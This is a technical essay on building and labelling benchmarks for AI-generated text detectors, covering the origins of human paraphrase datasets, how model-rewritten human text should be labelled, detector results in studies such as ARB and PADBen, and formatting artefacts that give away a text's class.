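Summarising may have lowered DIPPER's first-round score, but it happened only once, before the first round, so it can't explain the fall from 0.727 to 0.501. The printed examples show how far the meaning changed. GPT2-XL wrote that the dollar had risen 0.3 percent to $1.3240 per euro. By the fifth round of DIPPER, this had become "The Euro was less than a thousand rubles." Another sentence, about the dollar and the yen, became a remark about how hard it is to sustain momentum. These are new machine texts on a loosely related subject, so a detector's failure to catch them is weak evidence about whether paraphrasing hides machine authorship.

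Repeated paraphrasing doesn't always move a text this far from the original. In *PADBen*, Zha, Min and Shanu (2025) had a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, reword 100 human texts ten times in a row, and the distance from the originals (1 minus the cosine similarity) rose only from 0.085 to 0.134. They used a different embedding model, so these distances aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, but the drift was clearly mild. Dataset builders should measure the drift for their own paraphraser before choosing how many rounds to keep.

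A high similarity score doesn't prove that a paraphrase is good either. BART scored above 0.9 on MRPC and MultiPIT partly because it often changed almost nothing. In one example, all five rounds of paraphrasing returned the machine-written original unchanged, so the "paraphrase" cell contains the original text. If a detector still works on BART's paraphrases, the reason may be that BART barely changed the text.

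Embeddings can also miss small changes that reverse or falsify a statement. One BART paraphrase changed the exchange rate from 111.85 yen to 110.85 and left the rest of the sentence almost untouched. In one first-round DIPPER paraphrase, the dollar "slipped a quarter of a percent", although in the original it had risen against the yen. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) gives the example of flights from New York to Florida and flights from Florida to New York, which share every word but differ in meaning.

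### Where "human paraphrases" come from

The human pairs from MRPC, QQP and MultiPIT pass the similarity check, but that doesn't mean someone wrote the second text by rewording the first. The original papers describe quite different processes.

In *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases*, Dolan and Brockett (2005) built MRPC from 32,408 single-topic clusters of news articles collected from the web over two years. They searched the clusters for pairs of sentences that shared at least three words, had similar lengths and differed by at least eight word edits. A classifier then picked out likely paraphrases, and human judges accepted 3,900 of the 5,801 pairs they reviewed.

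Most of these pairs are two reports of the same event. Some come from rewording, because editors at news organisations revise and republish agency copy. But the filter on word edits removed the most lightly edited pairs, and nothing in a pair shows which sentence came first. The judges also applied a loose standard. Dolan and Brockett describe the accepted pairs as "mostly bidirectional entailments", and one sentence often contains a fact that the other lacks. They had tried a stricter standard, but it left them with practically identical sentences.

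QQP pairs are questions that different people asked. According to New's *Learning to Understand What People Ask on the Internet*, Quora users often post a question without realising that someone has already asked it in other words. Two users might each ask whether to learn Java or Python first, for example, without either paraphrasing the other. Questions labelled as duplicates can also differ in tone. In a sample of the data on Hugging Face, a neutral question about why some Indians eat with their hands is labelled a duplicate of one that adds "Isn't that disgusting?" Quora warns, in a description reproduced by Baselight, that its sampling makes the questions unrepresentative of those on the site.

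How strictly to define a paraphrase depends on what the data is for. *Improving Large-scale Paraphrase Acquisition and Generation*, by Dou, Jiang and Xu, introduced MultiPIT, a dataset of 130,000 sentence pairs from Twitter labelled under two definitions, one for identifying paraphrases and one for generating them. NLP-progress, a site that tracks language-processing datasets, explains the difference with two tweets, one saying that a tsunami hit Haiti and the other that 303 people died in it. The tweets are close enough for tracking the news, but a model that learned to paraphrase from such pairs might learn to add made-up details such as death tolls.

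XSum is even stranger because the human original and its "paraphrase" are two parts of the same web page. According to *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (2018), which introduced the dataset, the summary is the BBC article's introductory sentence, usually written by the article's author.

So in most HLPC pairs, the human paraphrase is another human original on the same subject. This undermines the design, because the human paraphrases were meant to include rewording on the human side, and most of the deliberate rewording still happened on the machine side. These pairs can show whether a detector's false positive rate holds up on a second set of human texts with similar content, but not how a human text's score changes when someone rewords it.

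Pairs from PAWS, another popular source, have a worse problem, because machines wrote many of the sentences. Zhang and colleagues designed PAWS to contain pairs that have nearly all their words in common but don't always mean the same thing. Their program swapped words within sentences from Quora and Wikipedia, using a language model to keep the results fluent. For Wikipedia, they also translated sentences into German and back. People corrected or rejected the swapped sentences, and five raters judged whether each pair had the same meaning. Swapping mostly changed the meaning, while 94.9% of the 26,897 back-translated pairs were paraphrases, so a translation system wrote many of the Wikipedia paraphrases.

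Zhang and colleagues then shuffled the order within each pair to hide which sentence was the source. They also made extra pairs by matching a word-swapped sentence with a back-translated one, so these pairs contain no human original. For part of their benchmark, Zha and colleagues took the first sentence as the human original and the second as the human paraphrase. These labels will often be wrong, because the order may be reversed or the pair may contain no untouched human sentence. If a detector flags a sentence mislabelled as the human original, the tester will record a false positive when the detector may have been right.

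Captions avoid the problem of machine authorship. *Paraphrase Acquisition from Image Captions* (2023) describes several collections in which paid workers wrote captions for the same picture or video, including one with five captions for each of 120,000 images. But the workers described what they saw, so the captions are also parallel texts by independent writers. The paper also notes that such collections are costly to scale.

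Nearly all of this material is short. *A Continuously Growing Dataset of Sentential Paraphrases* (2017) compares three corpora of news sentences and tweets whose average lengths range from 11.9 to 18.9 words. Dolan and Brockett suggest that this is because people don't normally write long paraphrases. Anyone building a dataset who wants human paraphrases of essays or articles will usually have to pay for them.

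### Commissioning real rewrites

Nighojkar and Licato show how this can work for sentences. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to keep a sentence's meaning and change its structure as much as possible. One model checked whether the old and new sentences implied each other. Another, BLEURT, measured how similar they were, usually on a scale from about −2.2 to 1.1. The payment in dollars was

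m / (1 + exp(5b))²

where b is the BLEURT score and m is 1 if the sentences implied each other and 0 if they didn't. A rewrite with a BLEURT score of 0 earned 25 cents and one with a score of −0.5 earned 85 cents. The most anyone could earn for a sentence was a dollar. Rewrites with scores above 0.5 earned nothing, so swapping in a few synonyms rarely paid. Workers could check the reward and revise before submitting, and the study stopped each person at $20 so that a few people wouldn't write most of the data.

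The task was hard. Of 5,007 attempts, including versions that workers only checked, 53.1% passed both tests, and about a quarter of the 1,631 sentences never got a passing rewrite. The payment formula also rewards extreme changes, which suits Nighojkar and Licato's aim of fooling paraphrase-detection models but could make the human paraphrases unlike ordinary rewording. For a detector test, a flat fee and a moderate minimum amount of change would be better. The instructions need a trial run whatever the payment scheme. In *Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection*, Jiang, Kummerfeld and Lasecki (2017) compared different instructions, incentives and workflows, which they treated as key factors in collecting paraphrases.

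UCREL's *Urdu Paraphrase Plagiarism Corpus (UPPC)* is a useful model for whole documents. Five university students wrote 75 paraphrases of 20 Wikipedia articles about well-known people, and volunteers wrote another 65 texts without consulting the articles. This lets a tester compare rewording with independent writing on similar subjects, which HLPC's human pairs can't do. The main weakness for detector testing is that only five people wrote the paraphrases, so one student's unusual style could noticeably change the false positive rate.

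Documents also cost much more to paraphrase than sentences. If writers earn $20 an hour and take half an hour to rewrite a 300-word text, 500 rewrites would cost $5,000. Having two people each spend five minutes checking every pair, at the same rate, would add about $1,700. A funded project can afford this, but the expense explains why researchers keep reusing free sentence pairs.

Paying people for rewrites has become riskier since Nighojkar and Licato's study, because a worker can now paste the text into a chatbot and submit the result. Machine paraphrases would then be labeled as human. As with other recent human texts, supervised sessions or keystroke logs are a safer check than a detector.

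Checking that a paraphrase keeps the original meaning takes both programs and people. A program can compare names, numbers and dates, which would have caught the altered exchange rate. A model that tests whether each text implies the other can catch missing or added claims, but such models work best on sentences, so a long document needs checking in parts. People should make the final decision. Zhang and colleagues had five raters judge each pair and kept only pairs on which at least four agreed. Each judgment took about 24 seconds, so five raters would need about 20 hours in total to judge 600 sentence pairs. Their raters agreed with the majority about 95% of the time on Wikipedia pairs. Dolan and Brockett's judges, who had to decide how much missing information was too much, agreed 84% of the time.

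The builder must also check that the wording has changed. *Towards Better Characterization of Paraphrases* (Liu and Soh, 2022) proposes one measure for differences in vocabulary and another for how far words have moved. Applying both to the human and machine pairs would show whether people and the model changed the text by similar amounts. If people restructure sentences and the model only replaces words, equal numbers of paraphrases won't make the comparison fair.

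Length is easier to control at the start than to correct afterwards. The builder can ask both the writers and the model to stay within a set margin of the original's word count, such as 15%. The builder can then compare the full range of lengths in all four cells, because cells with similar averages can still contain very different lengths. Dolan and Brockett required the shorter sentence in each of their final candidate pairs to have at least two-thirds as many words as the longer one. That rule is looser than a 15% margin, but the average XSum summary, at 8% of its article's length, would still fail it.

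Human and machine paraphrases should meet the same limits on meaning, rewording and length. If one version fails and cannot be repaired, the builder should remove all four versions of that source item. Removing only the failed text would make the cells unequal and leave the paraphrases with easier material than the originals. Removing whole items keeps the cells matched but can still overrepresent texts that are easy to paraphrase. To check whether this matters, the builder can compare the detector's false positive rates on the human originals from removed and retained items.

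## Labelling human text that a model has rewritten

A human document that a model has reworded fits none of the four cells, because the person and the model contributed different things. *ARB* (Perrone and Romano, 2026), a benchmark built around this problem, separates content origin (the source of a text's ideas, facts and structure) from linguistic surface (the source of its final wording).

| | Content from | Wording from |
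|---|---|---|
| Human original | a person | a person |
| Machine original | a model | a model |
| Machine paraphrase | a model | a model |
| Machine-rewritten human text | a person | a model |

The columns agree in the first three rows, so a binary label describes both. They differ in the last row, so a tester has to choose between labelling the text human for its content and machine-written for its wording.

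The same choice arose in August 2026, when Pangram flagged an op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller in The Wall Street Journal as 100% AI-generated. Druckenmiller replied that of course he had used AI. Paul Gigot, who edits the paper's editorial pages, defended the piece, saying that what matters is whether an op-ed "reflects an author's original argument". Pangram and Gigot could both be right, because Pangram's verdict was about who wrote the words and Gigot's defence was about who had the ideas, a distinction that *IDEALENS* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to illustrate.

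### The label rules in use

The simplest rule counts a text as machine-written if a model had any part in it. Many corpora follow it without saying so. The rule is easy to apply when the dataset's builder made every text, but it gives the same label to an essay in which a model corrected one comma and an essay that a chatbot wrote.

A second rule requires a minimum share of AI text. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, define it by giving each token one of three origins: human, AI or mixed. A human word that a model corrected is mixed. The AI ratio of a text is

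ar = number of AI tokens / number of all tokens

and the text's label is AI if ar ≥ τ. This τ is part of the labelling rule and has nothing to do with the threshold on a detector's score.

Mixed tokens count in the denominator of the AI ratio but not in the numerator, which can change the label of polished writing. Take a 400-token essay with 100 untouched human tokens, 80 tokens that a model wrote and 220 mixed tokens, which a human wrote and a model corrected. Its AI ratio is 80/400, or 0.20, so with τ at 0.5 the essay is labelled human. If the mixed tokens counted as AI, the ratio would be 0.75 and the essay would be labelled AI. The definition therefore tends to label corrected text by the origin of its content, as long as corrected words are recorded as mixed.

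Dycke and colleagues also describe rules for labelling parts of a document. One applies the minimum share to each sentence. Another assumes a fixed number of switches between human and AI passages and places them where they contradict the fewest token labels. Two more flag an AI sentence only if it breaks a policy on either its content or the prompt behind it. A policy on prompts could allow a sentence that came from "fix my grammar" but not one that came from "give me an argument". A further rule labels words as human if they match a reference collection of human writing, so a stock phrase counts as human even if a model generated it.

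Most corpora can't be relabelled under these rules, because nobody recorded who contributed which words. Dycke and colleagues recorded this in AITDNA, a set of more than 350 texts by 99 people. In sessions of about 90 minutes, each person wrote one text alone and three with a language model, aiming for 350 to 450 words each. They could ask the model to continue the text or revise a passage, then accept or reject the result. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The text editor logged every insertion, deletion, prompt and reply, so a tester can label the same text under each rule.

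Dycke and colleagues found that detectors often do well under particular label rules but not across all of them. They also found that synthetic collections of mixed text differ from real co-writing in the share of AI tokens and in how often authorship switches. AITDNA is better suited to comparing label rules than to measuring false positives, because only about a quarter of its texts are purely human, and a 1% false positive rate would mean wrongly flagging roughly one text.

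A third approach replaces the binary label with graded classes. Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*, report on a competition held by PAN, a long-running series on authorship analysis. In its second subtask, systems had to sort texts into six classes:

| Class | Test texts |
|---|---|
| Fully human-written | 34,509 |
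| Human-written, then machine-polished | 43,154 |
| Machine-written, then machine-humanised | 25,234 |
| Human-initiated, then machine-continued | 22,802 |
| Deeply mixed | 12,500 |
| Machine-written, then human-edited | 2,557 |

The organisers left out purely machine-written text, so the subtask covers only fully human text and text that was mixed or reworked. They ranked systems by macro-recall, the average of the six classes' recalls, because the classes differ so much in size.

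The best system, a version of the language model Qwen3-4B trained for the task, had a macro-F1 of 0.65, compared with 0.48 for the organisers' RoBERTa baseline. That baseline had reached 0.61 on the development set. The test texts came from different datasets, and the class proportions also differed. Human-initiated texts made up 4% of the training data, 51% of the development data and 16% of the test data. The scores therefore reflect unfamiliar sources and proportions as well as the difficulty of telling the classes apart.

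The six classes don't cover every case. For one of the test collections, the organisers had GPT-4o polish their own drafts and then edited the results for real use, a sequence that none of the six descriptions matches. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, instead distinguish surface polishing by AI from AI changes to discourse structure, which is close to the distinction between wording and content.

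Graded classes also still require a binary choice, because calculating a false positive rate means deciding which classes count as human. In the PAN test set, the human share is 25% if only fully human texts count, and 55% if the more than 43,000 machine-polished texts count as well.

### Four matched versions of 1,800 texts

The Authorship-Rewriting Benchmark (ARB) includes machine-rewritten human text as a separate category and compares it with the other versions of the same source texts. Perrone and Romano took 600 BBC articles from XSum, 600 stories from the Reddit collection WritingPrompts and 600 web pages from OpenWebText. Each text has 150 to 500 words, and each source has equal numbers of short, medium and long texts.

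Four open chat models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, each wrote three texts for every source item. First, the model wrote a new text, the machine original, from a topic such as the article's summary. Next, it rewrote the full human text, with instructions to keep every fact, add nothing, change the wording and sentence structure where possible, and stay at about the same length. Finally, it rewrote its own machine original under parallel instructions. This produced 7,200 texts of each of the three kinds, for a total of 23,400 texts including the human originals.

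The last task is the most useful part of the design. If detectors failed on all rewritten text, they would fail on both the machine paraphrases and the rewritten human text. Because the same model does both rewrites, a change of model can't explain a difference between them.

For each combination of source and generator, Perrone and Romano set the threshold at a 1% false positive rate, which allows six of the 600 human originals to score above it. They then averaged the results over the twelve combinations. The table shows the share of each kind of text that the detectors flagged.

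| Detector | Machine originals | Machine paraphrases | Machine-rewritten human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |
| RADAR | 66.8% | 64.6% | 12.2% |
| RoBERTa-Defense | 1.9% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| BERT-Defense | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

A second pass by the same model lowered Binoculars' rate by about 10 percentage points. On rewritten human text, its rate was 15.1% (95% interval 13.5% to 16.6%), which is 78 points below the rate for machine originals. This difference is too large for sampling error to explain.

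The difference looks smaller when measured by AUROC. Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.874 for human originals against rewritten human text, so it usually scored the rewritten text higher, but most rewritten texts still scored below the threshold. The AUROCs for Binoculars and RADAR were 0.666 and 0.596.

The two Defense classifiers, which are older trained models, detected almost nothing, so their results don't help in comparing the categories. BERT-Defense had an AUROC of 0.210 on machine originals. That is so far below 0.5 that its scale may have been reversed, but it may also have scored these models' writing as more human than human writing.

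Binoculars did better on rewritten stories than on rewritten news or web pages, a difference the averages don't show. The results come from fairly small open models and English text, so they don't show how often the same detectors would flag a human draft rewritten by a 2026 commercial chatbot.

### Whether stronger rewriting explains the gap

Although the instructions were parallel, the models changed the human texts more than they changed their own. Perrone and Romano measured this in several ways:

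| Comparison with the text before rewriting | Human text | Machine text |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance (0 = unchanged, 1 = entirely changed) | 0.602 | 0.348 |
| Vocabulary overlap | 0.463 | 0.587 |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.886 | 0.949 |
| Length relative to the earlier text | 0.798 | 0.887 |

The two kinds of rewritten text therefore differ both in whether a human or a model wrote the original and in how much the rewrite changed it. Perrone and Romano conclude that both differences probably contribute to the gap in flag rates. A cleaner test would compare rewrites that changed human and machine text by the same amount.

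Their own figures suggest that the amount of change explains only a small part of the gap in detection rates. Rewriting machine text, with an edit distance of 0.348, lowered Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate by 13 points and Binoculars' by 10. If the loss grew in proportion to edit distance, then at 0.602 Fast-DetectGPT would still catch about 69% of machine paraphrases and Binoculars about 75%. Their rates on rewritten human text were far lower, at 30.8% and 15.1%. The true relationship may not be proportional, but the loss would have to grow very sharply with edit distance to explain the gap.

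More rewriting may even have the opposite effect on human text, making a detector more likely to flag it. A heavier rewrite should usually look more machine-like because the model has chosen more of the words. The detector flagged 1% of the human originals and 15.1% of the rewritten versions. Perrone and Romano treat the difference between 93.5% and 15.1% as a loss, but the 93.5% is for machine originals, and these texts started as human ones.

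Models also tend to edit human writing more than machine writing. RAIDAR, a detector that Perrone and Romano cite, uses this tendency by having a model rewrite a text and measuring how much the text changes. The larger edit distance in ARB is therefore probably due partly to human origin. Equalising the amount of change would remove that part of the effect, so the test would be useful but narrower in scope.

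### A benchmark that changes the label between tasks

Zha and colleagues' PADBen benchmark also includes machine-rewritten human text. It has 16,233 human sentences, mostly from existing paraphrase collections such as MRPC and PAWS, and four types of text derived from them: machine originals, human paraphrases, machine-rewritten human text, and machine paraphrases after one or three rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the machine originals by continuing from the first 20% of each human sentence, using keywords from the rest.

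Zha and colleagues tested 11 detectors: four dedicated ones and seven language models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Kimi K2, prompted to judge the texts. Each of the five tasks compares two kinds of text. The table gives AUROCs for single sentences, with equal numbers of each kind.

| Label 0 | Label 1 | RADAR | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Human paraphrases | Machine-rewritten human text | 0.644 | 0.581 | 0.443 |
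| 2. Human originals | Machine originals | 0.789 | 0.672 | 0.583 |
| 3. Machine-rewritten human text | Machine paraphrases, one round | 0.628 | 0.505 | 0.499 |
| 4. Machine paraphrases, one round | Machine paraphrases, three rounds | 0.506 | 0.491 | 0.487 |
| 5. Human originals | Machine paraphrases, three rounds | 0.795 | 0.577 | 0.434 |

The fourth dedicated detector, GLTR, scored between 0.46 and 0.53, and the best single-sentence result that Zha and colleagues report for a prompted language model is 0.573. Some results improved when detectors could compare two versions of the same sentence. On the second task, RADAR reached an AUROC of 0.910, the highest in the benchmark, and Fast-DetectGPT reached 0.787.

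The first task labels machine-rewritten human text 1 and the third labels it 0, because the first goes by who reworded the text and the third by who wrote the original. A detector that gave such text higher scores would therefore do better on the first task and worse on the third. Neither label is wrong, but an average over the tasks would have no clear meaning.

PADBen also has no task that compares human originals with machine-rewritten human text, as ARB does. Zha and colleagues conclude that detection falls to between 0.526 and 0.748 when a model paraphrases human writing. But the 0.526 is RADAR's paired result on the fourth task, which contains no human writing.

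Many of the low scores are probably due to PADBen's texts being single sentences, which give a likelihood detector very little text to average over. On machine originals, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.983 in ARB, where the texts average more than 200 words, and 0.583 in PADBen. Length may not explain the whole gap, because the generators differ and the human opening of each PADBen sentence may make the machine originals harder to recognise. Even RADAR detected only 6% of PADBen's machine originals at a 1% false positive rate, so the benchmark is weak evidence of how these detectors perform on whole documents.

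Zha and colleagues argue instead that repeated paraphrasing moves both human-written and LLM-generated texts into an "intermediate laundering region", where the meaning has drifted but the patterns left by the generator survive. Their own measurements don't support this explanation well.

Zha and colleagues found that human text rewritten by a model was only 0.068 from the human originals in embedding distance. It was 0.214 from machine-generated texts, slightly further than the originals, which were 0.195 away. By this measure, the rewritten text does not lie between human and machine text, because it would then be closer to machine text than the originals are.

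The ten rounds of paraphrasing moved human texts only mildly away from the originals and didn't bring them closer to machine text. Their distance from a set of machine texts stayed at about 0.70 throughout. That is so much larger than 0.195 that the machine texts were probably about other subjects, in which case the distance would have stayed near 0.70 whatever paraphrasing did. The paths of the two groups overlap in two-dimensional plots, but Zha and colleagues found elsewhere in the same study that such plots can hide differences in the full set of dimensions.

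Nor do the generator's patterns clearly survive. Perplexity under GPT-2 XL gives a simpler account of several results:

| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Human originals | 106.8 |
| Human paraphrases | 107.5 |
| Machine originals | 77.8 |
| Machine-rewritten human text | 85.9 |
| Machine paraphrases, one round | 99.6 |
| Machine paraphrases, three rounds | 109.3 |

Three rounds of paraphrasing made machine text slightly less predictable than human text. That would explain why Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, which depend on predictability, did worse on the fifth task than on the second. RADAR did equally well on both, so paraphrasing didn't remove whatever it detects. The near-chance results on the third task can also be explained without a special region, because most of the detectors could barely recognise the machine originals.

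Human text that a model has rewritten is much closer in meaning to the human originals than to machine text, but its predictability is much closer to that of the machine originals. Its perplexity is 8 points above theirs and 21 points below that of the human originals. The two measurements used rewrites from different models, but the pattern is what one would expect if the content came from a person and the wording from a machine.

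### Low recall or a high false positive rate

Two studies from 2026 ran the detector Binoculars on human text that a model had reworded, using a threshold set to flag about 1% of unaltered human text. In ARB, Binoculars flagged 15.1% of the reworded text. Shill and Nandi, who altered human and machine texts from RAID in the same ways, found that it flagged 14% of human documents after DIPPER had paraphrased them.

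| | ARB | Shill and Nandi |
|---|---|---|
| Human text reworded by | four chat models | DIPPER |
| Label after rewording | machine | human |
| Share flagged by Binoculars | 15.1% | 14% |
| Name of that share | true positive rate | false positive rate |
| Perfect result | 100% | 0% |
| Errors per 1,000 texts | 849 | 140 |

Perrone and Romano label the rewritten texts as LLM-generated, so they describe the detector's failure to flag 85% of them as a severe loss of recall. Shill and Nandi label such texts as human, so they describe the ones flagged as false accusations, at 14 times the intended rate. If the two studies swapped labelling rules, the same texts and scores would give Perrone and Romano a false positive rate of 15.1% and Shill and Nandi a true positive rate of 14%.

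The figures are so close partly by coincidence. The studies used different human texts and paraphrasers, and their results for other detectors differ more. RADAR flagged 12.2% of the rewritten human texts in ARB but 3% in the RAID sample. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 30.8% in ARB and between 7% and 20% in the RAID sample, depending on the language model it used for scoring.

The labelling rule can also reverse the ranking of detectors. Among the three detectors that worked on ARB's machine originals, Fast-DetectGPT flagged the most rewritten human text and RADAR the least. Fast-DetectGPT is therefore the best of the three on this category if the text counts as machine-written, and the worst if it counts as human. In the latter case, a developer who tried to improve its recall on this text would be increasing its false positive rate.

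There is a good case for labelling the text machine-written, because these detectors examine wording and a model chose much of it. Some institutions restrict AI prose even when it is based on a human draft, and for them the detector should flag rewritten text. The submitter also may not have written the original. A student could have a model reword someone else's article, and labelling by the origin of the content would put the result in the human class. Zha and colleagues have this kind of appropriation in mind when they call the rewriting of human text "authorship obfuscation".

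The argument for labelling rewritten text as human is that people usually take a flag to mean that a machine wrote the text. If a student researches and drafts an essay and then has a model improve the English, that claim is wrong about most of the work. Dycke and colleagues note that policies commonly allow some writing with AI. Under such a policy, flagging this essay could lead to an accusation against a student who followed the rules, which is the harm that a limit on the false positive rate is supposed to prevent.

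Perrone and Romano chose the 1% limit partly because "false positives on human-authored or human-origin text can be costly", yet they count every flag on human-origin text as a success. However, they warn against reading the scores as judgements of authorship and recommend reporting each kind of text separately.

The better label depends on what the detector's user wants to claim. A 15.1% flag rate is low recall if the claim is that a model produced the wording, but a high false positive rate if the claim is that the person didn't write the essay. A tester who doesn't know which claim users will make can report the share of these texts flagged separately and leave them out of both recall and the false positive rate.

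If ARB's rewrites were labelled AI only above a minimum share of AI tokens, τ, the labels would depend on the value chosen for τ. A rough calculation from the average edit distance and lengths implies that between a quarter and a half of the words in a typical rewrite are new, while the rest appear in the human text in the same order. If the new words count as AI tokens, most of these texts would probably be labelled AI with τ at 0.2 and human with τ at 0.6.

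### Lightly polished text

The human label is most convincing when the model has changed very little. Saha and Feizi tested such cases in *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025). According to Bevendorff and colleagues, Saha and Feizi had four models polish 300 human texts, including emails, news and paper abstracts. Some prompts specified a degree of revision, from extremely minor to major, and others specified the share of words to change, from 1% to 75%. This produced about 11,700 polished texts.

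At the lowest setting, a model would change about three words in a 300-word text. If any AI involvement makes a text machine-written, those three changes would be enough to label it that way. Saha and Feizi instead count it as an error when a detector flags lightly polished text. The PAN organisers included 11,389 of Saha and Feizi's texts in their test set but put them in a separate class.

Shill and Nandi cite Saha and Feizi's result that the share of texts GLTR flagged rose from 6.8% to 40.9% after light editing. GLTR flagged 6.8% of the unedited texts because Saha and Feizi had tuned its threshold for accuracy rather than for a low false positive rate. A rise of 34 points is large at any threshold, but these figures can't be compared directly with those measured at a 1% false positive limit.

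Newer detectors also flag lightly edited human text. Rajendhran and colleagues ran Pangram 4, the 2026 version of the commercial detector, on GEDE, a collection of essays. It flagged 54.6% of the human essays after a language model had made minor corrections, and 94.3% after a model had rewritten them while preserving the content. Pangram 4 classifies text as "AI", "AI-assisted" or "human", but Rajendhran and colleagues reduced these to two categories, so the rates also depend on how they treated "AI-assisted".

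The rise from 54.6% to 94.3% supports the suspicion that heavier rewriting makes human text look more machine-like. If the same holds for Binoculars, lighter rewriting would have made ARB's rewritten human texts even harder to detect.

Pangram 4 and Binoculars give very different results on this kind of text. Pangram 4 flags nearly all of the rewritten essays, which almost solves the problem ARB exposed if the essays count as machine-written, but means that nearly all of them are false positives if they count as human.

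### Labelling by ideas

One objection to labelling text by the origin of its content is that a detector's only input is text, so once a model has replaced the wording, there may be nothing left from which to infer whose ideas they were. Rajendhran and colleagues tested this by deliberately removing the original wording.

Gemini models reduced about a million web documents to outlines, in which each item gives a passage's role, such as "evaluation", and a short description of its content. Gemini then paraphrased the outlines to remove phrases copied from the documents. For human documents, the share of outline text that Pangram 4 rated as human fell from 8.5% before the paraphrasing to 0.3% after it. The share was already low before the paraphrasing because a model had written the outlines. Almost all the wording in these outlines was therefore machine text, although every idea in them came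 from a document labelled human.

Rajendhran and colleagues trained a detector, IdeaLens, to predict from a document's paraphrased outline whether a human or an AI wrote the document. The labels came from an earlier version of Pangram. On 19 test sets of fully human and fully AI documents, IdeaLens caught 91.1% of the AI documents with a false positive rate of 0.6%. The content of a text therefore carries evidence of its source, even when a machine has written every word the detector sees.

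The next experiment separated ideas from wording. GPT-5.6 models wrote new documents from prompts that included increasing amounts of a human document's outline. When the prompts gave only the topic, IdeaLens flagged 94.9% of the results. When they gave the full human outline, it flagged 6.8%, while Pangram 4 still flagged 92.4%. When the outlines came from AI documents instead, IdeaLens flagged more than 96% at every level of detail, so longer prompts alone don't explain the drop. But this test favours IdeaLens, because the fullest prompts included an instruction to add nothing to the outline, so extracting an outline from the result should largely recover the one in the prompt.

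For the reverse case, 17 computer science graduate students and faculty members wrote 50 stories from outlines of AI-generated stories, without having read the AI-generated stories themselves. IdeaLens flagged 68% of the new stories and Pangram 4 flagged 8%. If the stories are labelled human because people wrote the wording, IdeaLens has a false positive rate of 68%, but if they are labelled AI because the ideas came from a model, Pangram 4 misses 92% of them. Most of the stories that IdeaLens labelled human contained events or details that the writers had added, so the label "AI ideas" is only partly true of those stories.

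Rajendhran and colleagues score detectors by the source of the ideas. On documents where the ideas and wording come from different sources, IdeaLens has an average accuracy of 81.3% and Pangram 4 has 25.9%. The label for ideas is always the opposite of the label for wording in these documents, so scoring the same verdicts by wording would give accuracies of 18.7% for IdeaLens and 74.1% for Pangram 4.

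Testers can use IdeaLens to measure something closer to content origin, but it infers that origin from features typical of human or AI ideas. It tends to rate items as human if they cite a source that readers could look up or mention a drawback, and as AI if their details could apply to almost anything. It could therefore attribute a person's own ideas to AI if that person writes in generalities.

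## Checking for features that give the class away

The human and machine texts in a corpus often differ in ways that have nothing to do with who wrote them, such as line breaks, length or a stock opening phrase. Such a difference is an artefact if it comes from how the builder assembled the corpus. A detector that relies on an artefact can score well on that corpus but fail on other text. Builders can find the common artefacts before release, mostly with simple programs.

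Gritsai, Voznyuk and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt at such checks in *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?*, a survey of 18 datasets from competitions and research papers. They replaced words with synonyms or shuffled sentences, then compared how far the embeddings of the human and machine texts moved. They concluded that every dataset failed at least one of their checks. However, they gave no cut-off for failing. They also assumed that good machine text should behave like human text, so a real difference between the two would count against a dataset. Voznyuk and Grabovoy, who both worked on the survey, later developed checks that are better at telling artefacts from real differences.

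### Classifying the texts without reading the words

The first check is a surface probe, a simple classifier that can't see which words a text contains. If it separates the classes well, a detector might be able to do the same without learning anything about wording. Voznyuk and Grabovoy used logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. Their 27 features were:

- four measures of size, such as the number of words and the average sentence length
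- four measures of vocabulary and word length, such as the share of words that occur only once
- the rates of ten punctuation marks
- four formatting features: the rates of line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes
- five other rates, such as those of digits and capital letters

They ran the probe on ten sets of scientific texts, with up to 10,000 documents per class, and always tested it on documents it hadn't been trained on. They then normalised the texts and ran the probe again. To normalise them, they replaced line breaks and repeated spaces with single spaces, and curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain ones. The table shows seven of the ten sets. IDMGSP, GPABench2 and CHEAT are collections of human-written and machine-written scientific papers or abstracts.

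| Texts | All 27 features (macro-F1) | All 27 after normalising (macro-F1) | Four formatting features (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv abstracts, SemEval-2024 | 0.997 | 0.729 | 0.997 |
| arXiv abstracts, M4 | 0.995 | 0.746 | 0.996 |
| arXiv abstracts, COLING 2025 | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.943 |
| Peer reviews, M4 | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.822 |
| Paper introductions, IDMGSP | 0.907 | 0.888 | 0.785 |
| Computer science abstracts, GPABench2 | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.547 |
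| Computer science abstracts, CHEAT | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.519 |

Across all ten sets, the probe's macro-F1 ranged from 0.833 to 0.997. On the arXiv abstracts, the four formatting features alone separated the classes almost perfectly. Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and a trained DeBERTa classifier scored no higher than 0.868 on the same abstracts.

The human abstracts had kept the line breaks of their source files, with a median line length of 76 characters, which fits the old convention of 80-column text. The generators' outputs came through an API as unwrapped blocks. Every human abstract in the SemEval-2024 set contained a double space, compared with 2.0% of the machine abstracts. Labelling a text human whenever it contained a double space would therefore be about 99% accurate.

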